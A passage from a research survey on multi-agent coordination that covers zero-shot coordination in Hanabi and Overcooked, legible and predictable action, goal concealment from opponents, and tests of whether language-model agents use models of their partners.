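| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 7.29 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

Other-Play agents did so well with Rank Bot because it also came from Other-Play training. They played very badly with Colour Bot, so they had learned to read one family of signals rather than Hanabi partners in general. Off-belief agents played adequately with all three bots. Their compatibility with each other depends on the newcomer having started from the same π₀ and reached a similar level, but interpreting hints as useful facts evidently works with other partners too. The method also needs a simulator of the game, and the players must move in turn or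 have their simultaneous moves put in order by the designer.

A much simpler method has since outperformed it in cross-play. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) used a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that rewards agents for keeping their choices partly random, and increased that reward. Randomness in training makes a private signal unreliable as it starts to form, so it is less likely to become established. After training, the agents always take their most probable action. Forkel and colleagues prove that, in an idealised setting, a strong enough reward leads every run to the same policy.

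Increasing the weight of this reward from 0.01 to 0.05 raised the two-player cross-play score from 15.45 to 24.45, while self-play stayed at about 24.5. A variant of the network reached 24.46, the best published result of this kind. That is close to the limit, because some deals make a score of 25 impossible. With five players, a weight of 0.01 gave 24.09 in self-play but only 0.32 in cross-play. A weight of 0.08 brought cross-play to 23.59 with the better network.

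The recipe fails where good play requires being nearly certain what a partner will do. Suppose showing Bob the animal takes 8 points off the score. A correct guess would still leave 2 points, more than the 1 point for quitting, but Alice learns to quit because Bob still acts partly at random and may guess wrong. In Yokai, another cooperative card game, the gap closed only when the agents were so random that they had learned almost nothing, so a small gap means little unless the score is also high.

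### Meeting many conventions in training

All these methods restrict the conventions that agents can form. An observer could instead learn to decode whatever convention its partner uses. In *Generalized Beliefs for Cooperative AI*, Muglich, Zintgraf and colleagues (2022) trained a network on games played by 6 or 12 different policies to predict a player's hidden cards from the game's history. The network predicted the cards in games played by a policy it had never seen almost as well as a network trained on that policy.

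They then trained an agent to play well with six SAD policies, with or without access to this network's internal state, and tested it on seven others. The SAD policies averaged 6.26 points in cross-play in this study. The new agent scored 10.29 without the belief network and 12.36 with it, so training with six partners seems to have added about 4 points and the belief network another 2. Policies trained with Other-Play averaged 16.88 in cross-play, and an agent trained with them scored 17.49 without the network and 18.30 with it, a difference that may be due to chance. A belief network trained only on SAD games also helped a little with Other-Play partners, so some of what it had learned carried over to a different style of signalling. The approach still depends on new partners using conventions similar to some in the network's training, and 12.36 is well below the 24 points the SAD policies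 score when paired with themselves.

On a rival view, training with varied partners is enough, without building in beliefs or symmetries. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) proposed one such method, fictitious co-play, in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. They trained 32 agents separately in self-play and saved a copy of each at the start, midpoint and end of training. A new agent then learned to cook with all 96 copies, and had to adapt to them because they were frozen. The experiments with recurrent cooks showed that such training can also lead an agent to represent its partner's abilities.

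The unfinished partners turned out to be essential. The table shows the average number of soups delivered, with and without them:

| New partner | All 96 partners | Only the 32 fully trained ones |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human players | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Held-out self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

The 32 finished agents already broke symmetries in different ways, so a lack of varied conventions cannot easily explain the poor scores in the last column. The results fit Gessler and colleagues' argument that the main obstacle in this game was unfamiliar situations, such as clumsy partners leaving onions and plates in odd places. But the held-out and untrained agents resembled the unfinished partners, which gave the full set an advantage in those two tests.

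Diversity in training has to cover the ways a new partner will differ, which nobody knows in advance. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varies the kitchens as well as the partners. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025) varies the size of the training population in Hanabi from 2 to 15 and tests its agents with 40 partners whose own training did not prepare them for strangers. Chirra and colleagues object that the held-out partners in such tests can be diverse without resembling the partners an agent will actually meet.

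### Kitchens that need a shared signal

Gessler and colleagues designed OvercookedV2 so that practice with unfamiliar situations would not be enough for agents to coordinate with new partners. In all its new layouts, only one cook knows the recipe. In the Grounded Coordination layouts, that cook can press a button that displays the recipe, but doing so carries a penalty. Self-play agents avoid the penalty by placing an ingredient on the middle counter as a code, which a new partner doesn't understand. The Test-Time layouts have no button, and the cooks learn only whether a delivery was right, so new partners have to develop a code as they play. In Demo Cook, the informed cook can show the recipe by what it puts in the pot.

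The next table compares the cross-play scores of the methods Gessler and colleagues tried with those Chirra and colleagues obtained in November 2026 using policies written by coding agents. Scores can be negative because agents lose points for wrong dishes.

| Layout | Self-play training | Varied starts | Other-Play | Fictitious co-play | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
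| Grounded, simple | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 | 137 | 134 |
| Grounded, ring | −12 | −16 | −9 | 6 | 150 | 130 |
| Test-Time, simple | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 | 155 | 172 |
| Test-Time, wide | −30 | −12 | −11 | 23 | 177 | 218 |
| Demo Cook, simple | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 | 191 | 196 |
| Demo Cook, wide | 40 | 60 | 62 | 13 | 211 | 203 |

Varied starting states made a large difference only in the simple Demo Cook layout, which suggests that the agents' conventions do clash in the other layouts. Agents trained with fictitious co-play often did almost as well in cross-play as in self-play, but mostly because they did poorly in both. Gessler and colleagues note that their training population was small.

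The coding agents could test their programs only in self-play games, but they were told to write a policy that would work with independently written partners. Some of the programs signal a convention, check whether the partner follows it, and switch to another if not. Claude Fable 5.1 also wrote alternative partners to test its own policy with. When Chirra and colleagues asked instead for the highest self-play score, the more capable models produced policies with *larger* gaps, apparently because they were better at finding specialised conventions.

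Separately written programs may work together because the language models that wrote them learned similar ideas about what actions mean. Their success would then also depend on the newcomer sharing that background. The models are less likely to have simply recalled the game, since GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six layouts and the programs also worked together on two layouts made for the study. Programs by different models were also compatible, especially those by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

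### Which newcomer?

Cross-play usually pairs agents that differ only in the random seed of their training. An agent from another laboratory might be trained with the same method but different code. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether this matters, using 11 versions of Other-Play for the game Yokai that differed in network type and other technical details. Agents scored 4.89 on average with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions. These scores suggest that such differences matter little, although the test covered only one method in one game.

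Research on *zero-shot coordination* aims to develop methods whose agents can work together at first meeting, and generally assumes that all the agents are trained by the same method. In *ad hoc teamwork*, an agent must join partners of any origin, including those trained by other methods, typically by learning about them during play. Chirra and colleagues' latest results for two-player Hanabi show how much these two aims can differ. Besides cross-play, they tested agents with bots trained on more than 147,000 human games, and with Will-Hanabi, a bot that follows the H-Group conventions, a written set that many human players use.

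| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play | Bots trained on human games | Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard self-play training | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| High randomness in training | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| The same, given the conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
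| Hybrid, with a program by GPT-6 Astra | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

Agents from separate runs trained with high randomness coordinate almost perfectly with each other, but with either kind of bot they do about as badly as agents from standard self-play. They all learn the same way of playing, which these bots do not share. A high cross-play score is therefore necessary but far from sufficient for working with new partners.

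Reading the conventions in advance solved the problem for Will-Hanabi, which scores 21.05 when playing with copies of itself, but did not help with the bots trained on human games. The programs also played Hanabi worse than neural networks, probably because it is hard to write code that tracks what a long history of hints implies.

The hybrid combines the two by training a neural network in self-play with an added penalty, equal to 0.2 times the surprisal, under the network's own policy, of the action the program would have taken. The penalty steers the network towards the written conventions, while self-play teaches it to use them well. The hybrid scores highest with both kinds of bot and loses only about 0.3 points in cross-play.

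## Can an agent act so that its partners read it more easily?

An agent can help its partners by choosing actions that reveal its goal, even if they are less direct. *Active Legibility in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a leader and a follower that have to meet at one of several exits from a maze. Only the leader knows which exit. If the leader takes the shortest route to exit B, its first five steps fit exit C equally well, so the follower trails after it and makes a detour. Together they need 18 moves. If the leader takes a longer route that makes sense only for B, the follower recognises the goal sooner and takes a shortcut, and together they need 16 moves.

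Here the follower observes its partner, the leader. Inverse planning helps the follower make better use of the evidence in the leader's actions, and legible action improves that evidence. The leader's detour is worthwhile only because it saves the follower more moves than it adds for the leader.

### From robot motion to teams of agents

Legible action began as a way of planning robot movements for people to watch. In the model of Dragan and colleagues, the observer asks how much of a detour the movement so far would be on the way to each possible goal g:

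P(movement | g) = exp(−detour(g))

detour(g) = C(movement so far) + C(best way on to g) − C(best way to g from the start)

where C is the cost of a movement. Suppose a cook wants onions, and the observer thinks onions and dishes equally likely. If the cook heads straight for the onions, the detour is 0 for onions and perhaps 0.5 for dishes, so the observer gives onions a probability of 0.62. If the cook swings out to the side, away from the dishes, the detours might be 0.3 and 2.3, and the probability rises to 0.88. Exaggeration costs the cook something, but it makes the wrong goal look much worse.

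Exaggeration can also go too far, so Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, limited how far a movement could stray from what an observer would expect. In their tests with people, exaggeration within this limit made the robot's goal significantly clearer, but exaggeration beyond it confused people and made them less confident that they knew the goal. The formula above does not predict this, but an observer that allowed for the robot having none of the goals being considered would lose confidence in the same way.

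*Guess what I'm doing* (2022), by Faria, Melo and Paiva, extended legibility to sequences of decisions with uncertain outcomes. Their agent learns from a legibility reward, which Liu and colleagues write (leaving out a scale factor) as

r(s, a) = exp(Q_g(s, a)) / Σₘ exp(Qₘ(s, a))

where g is the agent's true goal, the sum runs over all the possible goals, and Q is the value of the action for each. The agent does not have to keep track of what anyone believes, so the computation stays manageable.

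However, the formula compares the value of one action across goals and ignores the other actions the agent could have taken. Suppose the onions are one step to a cook's left and the dishes are five steps to its right. Reaching the goal is worth 10, and each step subtracts 1. A step to the right is worth 7 if the cook wants onions, since it can still turn back, and 5 if it wants dishes. The formula gives this step a reward of 0.88 for showing that the cook wants onions. An observer using inverse planning would give onions a probability of only 0.12, because a cook that wanted onions would have done better to step left. The reward therefore partly measures how close the agent is to its own goal, regardless of what its latest move suggests. It still encourages the agent to keep away from other goals, which often makes its own goal clearer.

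### A bonus for changing the follower's mind

Liu and colleagues reward the leader for its effect on the follower's belief about which exit is the goal. The follower starts by treating all the exits as equally likely and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule as it watches the leader. The leader keeps an estimate of these probabilities, which it can get directly from the follower during training. If it can't, it has to infer them from whether the follower's actions fit the true goal.

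After each move, the leader measures the remaining doubt D and adds a bonus to its ordinary reward:

r′ₜ₋₁ = rₜ₋₁ + β (Dₜ₋₁ − Dₜ)

Here β sets the weight of the bonus, not how rational the observer assumes its partner is. The bonus is positive when a move brings the follower's belief closer to the truth and negative when it misleads the follower. With several followers, the leader can give more weight to those whose understanding matters most.

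The paper defines D as the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the follower's belief b to the truth, a distribution that gives the true exit a probability of 1 and the others 0:

D = Σₓ b(x) log [ b(x) / truth(x) ]

This is infinite whenever the follower has any doubt, because it divides by zero for every wrong exit that the follower still considers possible. Taking the divergence in the other direction solves the problem. Every term except the one for the true exit g then vanishes, which leaves

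D = −log b(g)

With four exits, D starts at log 4 = 1.39 and falls to 0 when the follower is certain.

Now compare two routes in a maze with four exits. On both, the leader's first step rules out two exits. The clear route rules out the third at the second step, the direct route only at the sixth. The last two columns give the total bonus divided by β:

| Route | Belief in true exit after step 1 | After step 2 | After step 6 | Bonus, γ = 1 | Bonus, γ = 0.9 |
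|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.39 | 1.10 |
| Clear | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.39 | 1.32 |

Without discounting, the intermediate values of D cancel, so the bonuses add up to the total doubt removed, which is the same for both routes. The leader therefore gains from being clear early only because discounting makes later bonuses count for less.

Discounting also lets the leader earn a bonus without teaching the follower anything. Suppose the leader raises the follower's belief in the true exit from 0.5 to 0.9, then walks back and lets it fall to 0.5 again. The first move earns 0.59β and the second loses 0.59β, but with γ = 0.9 the loss counts for only 0.53β, so the loop earns 0.06β. Liu and colleagues argue that a loop that restores the follower's original belief cannot earn a positive bonus. However, their proof replaces all the discount factors with 1, which gives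 a valid upper bound only if no move increases the follower's doubt.

The damage is limited, because the total bonus cannot exceed β times the initial doubt. A leader that repeated this loop forever would collect 0.31, less than the 0.59 it would get for raising the belief to 0.9 and leaving it there. With a small β and a penalty for every move, looping would not increase the leader's total reward.

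Multiplying Dₜ by γ would close the loophole, but it would also turn the bonus into potential shaping, which does not change the optimal policy. If doubt counts as zero once the game ends, every route would then earn the same total bonus, so the bonus would give the leader no reason to be clear.

Even without a bonus, a leader has a reason to be clear, because it succeeds only when the follower also reaches the exit. If it could work out how every route affects the follower, it would already take the right amount of detour, and the bonus could only distort that choice. The bonus helps because it immediately rewards an informative step. Without it, the leader has to learn by trial and error that its early moves affect how soon the follower reaches the exit many moves later.

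### What happened in the maze

The experiments used a 10 × 16 maze with four exits. Without the bonus, the follower predicted the right exit in fewer than 70% of episodes and took nearly half the journey to do so. As Liu and colleagues increased β, the share of correct predictions rose to nearly 100%, and the follower recognised the exit after about a quarter of the journey.

With β = 0.01, agents trained by Q-learning, a simple reinforcement-learning method, reached an average score of 0.89. The best method without legibility, in which two agents learn separately by Q-learning, scored 0.54. With β = 0.1, performance fell sharply, although the follower recognised the goal even more reliably. The leader was probably putting too much emphasis on being understood over finishing the task.

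The difference between 0.89 and 0.54 is not all due to legibility, since the new method also gives the follower an explicit way to infer the leader's goal. Liu and colleagues ran a fairer test with two other learning algorithms, keeping the goal inference and removing only the bonus, and found smaller effects. The bonus raised the success rate from 15% to 20% with SARSA, a relative of Q-learning, and by 10% with a deep Q-network. Even with the bonus, both algorithms had negative scores, far below the 0.54 of plain Q-learning. The researchers ran each algorithm only five or six times.

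The reported rewards also don't fit the stated scoring, in which the agents receive 1 point for finishing and lose 0.1 for each move. A pair that needed just two moves would score 0.8, which is below 0.89, so the reported scores must use a different scale. With D = −log b(g) and β = 0.01, the whole bonus is at most 0.014 points, less than the 0.1 lost on a single extra move. It could affect how the leader learns and which of two equally short routes it chooses, but not justify a detour. The bonus would be much larger if the researchers used the divergence as printed and replaced its zeros with a tiny number. With 10⁻⁸, for example, it could reach about 0.12 points at β = 0.01 and 1.2 at β = 0.1, more than the point for finishing. That would explain why the larger weight did so much harm, though the paper doesn't describe how the program handled the zeros.

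In a second task, three agents moved around obstacles towards one of six landmarks, and only the first agent knew which one. The second could watch the first, and the third could watch only the second, so the information had to pass down the chain. The best version with the bonus scored −1.39, compared with −1.88 for the best method without legibility or goal recognition. The published scores do not include the same algorithm without the bonus.

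Liu and colleagues designed both tasks so that recognising a goal would matter, and they say that performance on other tasks is unknown. They also had to choose the form of the bonus by hand. A follow-up, *Automate Legibility through Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), instead learns a legibility function alongside the ordinary reward function and looks for a good balance between them.

### When a detour does not pay

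*Teammates, Am I Clear?* (Faria, Melo and Paiva, 2025) compared legible and ordinary leaders on two more familiar tasks. The leader knew the order in which the team had to collect its targets, and the follower had to infer the next target. The follower was the same kind of agent in both conditions. The legible leader maximised only its legibility reward, with no weight like β to balance legibility against speed.

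In the foraging task, the two agents had to collect six items that neither could pick up alone. The researchers ran 250 simulations for each type of leader on each of seven grids, from 5 × 5 to 20 × 20. Teams with a legible leader finished significantly faster on five of the grids. On the other two, they were about one step faster (38 steps against 39, and 54 against 55), which could be due to chance. With a legible leader, the follower recognised the next item half a step to a full step sooner on the smaller grids and 8 to 17 steps sooner on the larger ones. The larger grids gave the leader more routes to choose from, and a wrong guess probably delayed the follower more.

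In the pursuit task, two hunters had to catch seven prey that kept as far away from them as possible. On a 10 × 10 grid, the team with the legible leader needed about 90 steps, while the team with an ordinary leader needed 113. On the two larger grids, the teams were equally fast, taking about 135 steps on one and 315 on the other, even though the legible leader's follower still recognised the next prey sooner on the 15 × 15 grid. Faria and colleagues suggest that the ordinary leader's direct approach gave the prey less opportunity to cluster, which offset the benefit of legibility. They propose that a leader should switch to the most efficient actions when clusters begin to form.

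A rough calculation shows when a detour is worth taking. If the follower would guess wrong with probability p and lose w moves as a result, a detour of d moves that prevents the mistake saves the team moves on average only if

p × w > d

With p = 0.5 and w = 10, the leader can make up to five extra moves without losing more than it saves. If the follower already knows the leader's habits and would guess wrong only one time in ten, even a two-move detour loses more than it saves. So does a detour when the follower is so close to both exits that a wrong guess hardly matters. If the detour makes the leader late for something urgent, such as catching fleeing prey, d is larger than the number of extra steps.

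The surroundings may also offer no clearer route, even to an agent willing to be less efficient. Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, tested legible planning in several standard planning problems. More legible plans were generally less efficient, and some problems allowed much less improvement in legibility than others. They, too, needed a weight to balance legibility against efficiency.

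A move can inform an observer only if the observer sees it. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) uses a maze with three possible goals in which the observer sees only one row, so the agent can signal its goal by where it crosses that row. If it crosses on the left, the observer strongly believes it is heading for the left goal. In *Optimizing pathfinding for goal legibility and recognition in cooperative partially observable environments*, Bernardini, Fagnani and colleagues (2024) jointly plan the paths and the method of recognising them, and report that this works as well with a partial view as with a full one.

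### Doing what the partner expects

An agent can also make coordination easier by avoiding surprises, without working out what anyone believes about its goal. In *Predictability Awareness For Efficient and Robust Multi-Agent Coordination*, Chiva Gil, Mustafa and colleagues (2024) start from the fact that a robot often has a model for predicting how others will move. It can use the same model to predict itself, as an estimate of what the others expect of it. It then chooses the plan with the lowest total of

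cost of step k + γᵏ λ KL(plan at step k ‖ prediction at step k)

over all the steps, where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence and λ is the weight given to being predictable. If plan and prediction are both bell curves of width σ, the divergence is the squared distance between their centres divided by 2σ². With σ = 1 metre, a plan that strays 1 metre from the prediction therefore costs 0.5λ, and one that strays 2 metres costs 2λ. The discount makes surprises in the near future count most, since the prediction for later steps will change anyway. (The paper calls such behaviour predictable, but it comes closer to what Chakraborti and colleagues call explicable.)

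This helped most where several solutions were equally good. In one test, four robots at the corners of a square had to swap places diagonally, which works if they all pass on the left or all pass on the right. Setting λ to 2.5 cut a robot's average revision to its plan at each step from 2.12 to 0.52. In simulated traffic, cars without the penalty got stuck waiting for each other in 30% of runs at a T-junction and 73% of runs where lanes merged, while cars with the penalty never got stuck. When the cars merged, the one joining the lane consistently gave way, as human drivers usually do.

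Chiva Gil and colleagues call the effect a "soft social convention". The prediction model slightly favours one of the solutions, and every agent moves towards it. This convention depends on the agents sharing a prediction model. An agent that tries to be predictable by its own model could surprise a newcomer that uses a different one. The researchers suggest that warehouse robots could share a model, and that self-driving cars could do so through an industry standard.

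The approach can also backfire if the observer is wrong. In another test, a robot was heading for goal B, but the simulated observer gave goal A a probability of 0.7. With a moderate λ, the robot approached B in a way that gradually corrected the observer's belief. With λ = 20 or 40, it did what the observer expected, which made the observer even surer of A, and it never reached B. A legible agent in the same position would move quickly to show that the observer was mistaken. Avoiding surprise is useful mainly when the observer's expectations are roughly right or when the agent does not mind which solution the group settles on.

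Chiva Gil and colleagues also placed a single car among recorded human traffic. Without the penalty, it crashed in 27% to 87% of runs, depending on the scene, and with λ = 75 it never crashed. With λ = 120, it crashed in only one scene, in 23% of runs, and there it travelled half as far as it had without the penalty. These tests show that the penalty made the car drive more like a person, which kept its predictions of the other cars accurate. They don't show that other drivers could read it more easily, because the recorded cars could not react to it.

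### Why not just say it?

In Liu and colleagues' maze, a two-bit message would be enough to name one of the four exits and remove all the follower's doubt before the first move. Even the most legible leader needed about a quarter of the journey to do this. None of the methods they compared could send messages during the game, so the results do not show that legible action is better than messaging. According to the survey *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), legible action is often worse than messaging. An action that must both do a job and carry information may do the job less well, and the observer cannot always tell whether the agent meant it as a signal.

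Agents that can send messages still have to choose what to send. *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) finds that the goal is the most informative thing to state, because the listener can infer much of the plan from it. In *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (2025), agents instead send a compressed version of the path they expect to take, on the grounds that it gives a teammate much more information than the goal alone. The better choice depends on what the listener cannot infer. A follower that has to reach the same exit only needs to know which exit it is, but a cook that has to avoid a collision needs to know which side of the counter its partner will take, and the goal may not reveal this if two equally good routes lead to it.

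But messages can be lost, outdated or malicious. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026) lists these problems among the reasons why vehicles also need to read each other's movements, such as the slight braking of a car that is about to give way. Messages also require a shared code. An agent from a different training run may not understand that "red" means "exit B", but if it can plan a route through the maze, it can see that the leader's path makes sense only for B. Legible action is therefore most useful when agents have no reliable channel or no common language, and when a few extra steps matter little.

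An agent can check whether its signals work without asking its partners what they believe. *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures how much one agent's action changes its teammates' certainty about their own next actions. The measure requires the teammates' policies but not their rewards. However, a teammate may also become more certain about a wrong action, such as heading for the wrong exit.

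### Hiding a goal

The same calculation lets an agent conceal its goal from an opponent. With a negative β, Liu and colleagues' bonus would reward a leader for moving the observer's belief away from the true goal. If the observer's belief in the true exit falls from 0.25 to 0.01, the doubt grows by log 25 ≈ 3.2. The leader therefore earns more by convincing the observer of a wrong exit than by leaving it undecided among all four. To hide its goal without misleading the observer, the leader needs a different objective, such as revealing as little information as possible.

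*Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) extended the mathematics of legible movement to deception. *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization* (2018) trains reinforcement-learning agents with an information-based objective that can make them either share their goals with partners or hide them from competitors. An agent may be able to hide its goal without taking a longer route. When the leader in the maze takes the shortest route to B, an observer can't tell for five steps whether it is going to B or C. Deception works less well if the observer expects it, because a suspicious observer will no longer assume that a detour reveals the agent's goal.

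A team facing an opponent may want a plan that its own members can read but the opponent cannot. *Finding plans subject to stipulations on what information they divulge* (2018) treats this as a planning problem in which some information must reach the observer and other information must not. It considers the worst case, so a plan is safe only if the observer could not work out the secret from everything it has seen. If a teammate and an opponent see the same moves and know the same things, any move that reveals the goal to one also reveals it to the other. The team then needs an advantage such as a private channel, a better view or an agreed code. Faria and colleagues' pursuit task did not test this problem, because their prey kept as far as they could from both hunters and did not try to predict which of them the hunters would chase next.

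## Do language-model agents use models of their partners?

Language models learn how people and agents generally behave from training on large amounts of text. A language-model agent can therefore predict, the first time it enters the kitchen, that somebody carrying an onion is probably on the way to a pot, while a cook trained by reinforcement learning needs many episodes to learn this. If asked, the language-model agent can also say what it expects its partner to do, but it may not use that prediction when it chooses its own actions.

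Many early benchmarks, which *FANToM* (2023) lists, had models read short stories and answer questions about characters with false beliefs. *ToMBench* (2024) reports that the results conflicted. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored very well on some false-belief stories, but critics suspected that the models relied on accidental cues in the text. Even a model that passes without relying on such cues has only answered a question about a story in which it plays no part, so these tests did not examine whether agents use models of their partners.

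### Predicting a partner and adapting to it

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call the ability to predict another agent *literal* theory of mind, and the ability to adapt to that agent *functional* theory of mind. They measure the first by the share of correct predictions. For the second they use regret, which is the reward an agent loses by not responding to its partner in the best way:

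regret = Σₜ (r*ₜ − rₜ)

Here rₜ is the reward the agent earned in round t, and r*ₜ is what the best response to that partner would have earned. In people the two abilities usually go together, so a test of one is a fair test of the other. Riemer and colleagues argue that we can't assume this of language models. The graduate textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) has a section on the gap between the two abilities.

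The idea came from an odd result in rock, paper, scissors. Language models played 100 rounds against a partner that made the same choice every time. A win adds 1 point and a loss subtracts 1. Against a partner that always plays rock, an agent that always plays paper has no regret, and one that chooses at random has an average regret of 1 point per round. The researchers also asked each model to predict its partner's next choice, and calculated what its regret would have been if it had acted on those predictions.

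| Agent | Correct predictions | Regret per round if it acted on them | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning rule | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled 32B | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |

Llama 2 predicted almost every move but still played about as badly as if it had chosen at random. Similarly, in a game where the players need to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, Mixtral predicted 97.3% of its partner's choices but lost 2.06 points per round. It would have lost only 0.22 per round if it had acted on its predictions.

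To test whether the models were simply not consulting their predictions, the researchers had Mixtral make a prediction first and put it into the prompt for the next move. Its regret in rock, paper, scissors was no lower (0.64). When they told a newer model, Llama 3 70B, what its partner was about to do, it still lost 0.24 points per round, or 0.15 when the prompt also stressed maximising the reward. The simple learning rule, which started out knowing neither the payoffs nor the partner, lost 0.08. Llama's losses cannot come from bad predictions, because the prompt contained the partner's next move, so the model failed to work out how to respond to it.

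DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, showed the reverse pattern, playing better than the learning rule but predicting badly. This is possible because a player can learn that paper keeps winning without ever predicting rock. Low regret therefore doesn't prove that an agent has a model of its partner, and Riemer and colleagues do not require one. DeepSeek-R1's success was also inconsistent. Against partners that respond in kind, it did very well in the coordination game but lost 0.91 points per round in rock, paper, scissors.

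A task can reveal functional theory of mind only to the extent that the best response differs between partners. Riemer and colleagues propose measuring this difference by playing the best response to one partner against a randomly drawn partner and averaging the regret, which is how much less it earns than the best response to the drawn partner. Suppose there are three partners in rock, paper, scissors, and each always plays a different move. The response then wins a third of the time (a regret of 0), ties a third of the time (1) and loses a third of the time (2), so the average regret is 1. When the average is close to zero, one routine works well against every partner, so a high score on the task is not evidence of partner modelling.

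### Two agents keeping house

A matrix game leaves out most of what makes teamwork hard. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues, 2026) tests pairs of language-model agents on 1,000 household tasks, such as moving plates from a dining table to the kitchen. One agent controls a robot and the other a simulated human. Both can carry objects, but only the human can clean, fill, pour, or switch appliances on and off. The agents know the layout of the house but have to find the objects, and each sees only what is in its own field of view. They cannot message each other.

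The researchers could switch three aids on or off separately:

- *Seeing the partner.* When both agents are in the same room, each learns what the other is visibly doing, such as "Picking apple_0". It also receives what the other can see at that moment.
- *Sharing object locations.* When the agents are in the same room, each receives everything the other knows about where objects are and what state they are in, but not who moved them.
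- *Predicting the partner.* Before choosing its own action, each agent has to state what its partner will do next.

They ran all eight combinations with Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V3.2 and a compressed version of Llama 3.1 70B.

Adding only the ability to see the partner reduced wasted effort for every model. An agent that sees its partner pick up the apple can avoid going after it. The share of actions that moved things unnecessarily fell from 38.2% to 28.1% for DeepSeek, from 44.3% to 33.0% for Gemini, from 39.4% to 36.5% for the larger Llama and from 62.3% to 58.5% for the smaller one.

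Sharing object locations shortened episodes by 25% for Gemini and 23% for DeepSeek but barely changed their success rates. For the small Llama, sharing locations alone lowered success from 60.9% to 54.3% and raised wasted effort to 69.6%. Szlatincsán and colleagues suggest that the model could not infer why objects had appeared in new places, because nothing in the shared information pointed to its partner. When it could also see its partner, success rose to 62.3%, its best result.

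Having to predict the partner lowered success in 15 of 16 comparisons. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed without and with the instruction:

| Other aids | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.9 → 55.0 | 76.0 → 72.9 | 80.4 → 76.0 | 82.3 → 75.2 |
| Sharing locations | 54.3 → 56.2 | 76.9 → 72.1 | 79.9 → 75.8 | 82.2 → 75.6 |
| Seeing the partner | 58.8 → 56.6 | 76.2 → 72.5 | 81.2 → 79.1 | 83.6 → 78.4 |
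| Both | 62.3 → 57.2 | 77.5 → 72.8 | 81.1 → 78.6 | 82.4 → 80.0 |

The drops range from 2.1 to 7.1 points. The single rise, of 1.9 points, is small enough to be chance.

The researchers ran each setting only once. The standard error of a difference between two runs is about 2 points, so the smaller drops are weak evidence on their own. The overall pattern is stronger evidence, because a result this lopsided would have a probability of about 0.0005 if the instruction made no difference and the comparisons were independent. However, the comparisons are not fully independent, because every run used the same tasks.

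### Leaving the plate for someone else

Szlatincsán and colleagues' explanation is premature commitment, in which an agent acts on what it has predicted instead of what it can see. For example, if an agent wrongly predicts that its partner will take the last plate, it treats the plate as dealt with, and the plate stays where it is.

The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Wasted effort fell in 11 of the 16 comparisons when agents had to predict, which suggests that they were leaving more to each other rather than getting in each other's way more often. With DeepSeek, the other aids raised the robot's accuracy in predicting the type of action from 27.9% to 49.0%, and the loss of success shrank from 7.1 points to 2.4, as the explanation would suggest. Gemini followed this pattern only loosely, and the two Llamas did not follow it at all.

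A small calculation shows why a mediocre prediction can be worse than none. Suppose one plate is left to move. If both agents go for it, one of them wastes a trip, which costs 1. If neither does, the task fails, which costs 10. An agent that gives its partner a probability p of taking the plate should leave it only if

10 (1 − p) < p

that is, if p is above 0.91. Below that, it should fetch the plate itself and risk a wasted trip. An agent that treats its best guess as a fact will leave the plate far too often.

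Sivakumaran and colleagues argue that describing a partner's intent in language tends to commit an agent to a single estimate even when several fit. Instead of using words, their method trains an agent to produce a fixed number of vectors that match the activations in its partner's network while the partner reasons. The vectors can match only if both networks represent things in the same way, so they used the same model for both agents during training.

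The instruction to predict also made the prompt longer and added a description of everything the partner could do. For each decision, the agent had to fit both the prediction and the reasoning about its own task into 250 generated tokens (word fragments). Some of the harm could therefore come from distraction, regardless of what the agent was asked to predict.

### When a correct prediction is only an observation

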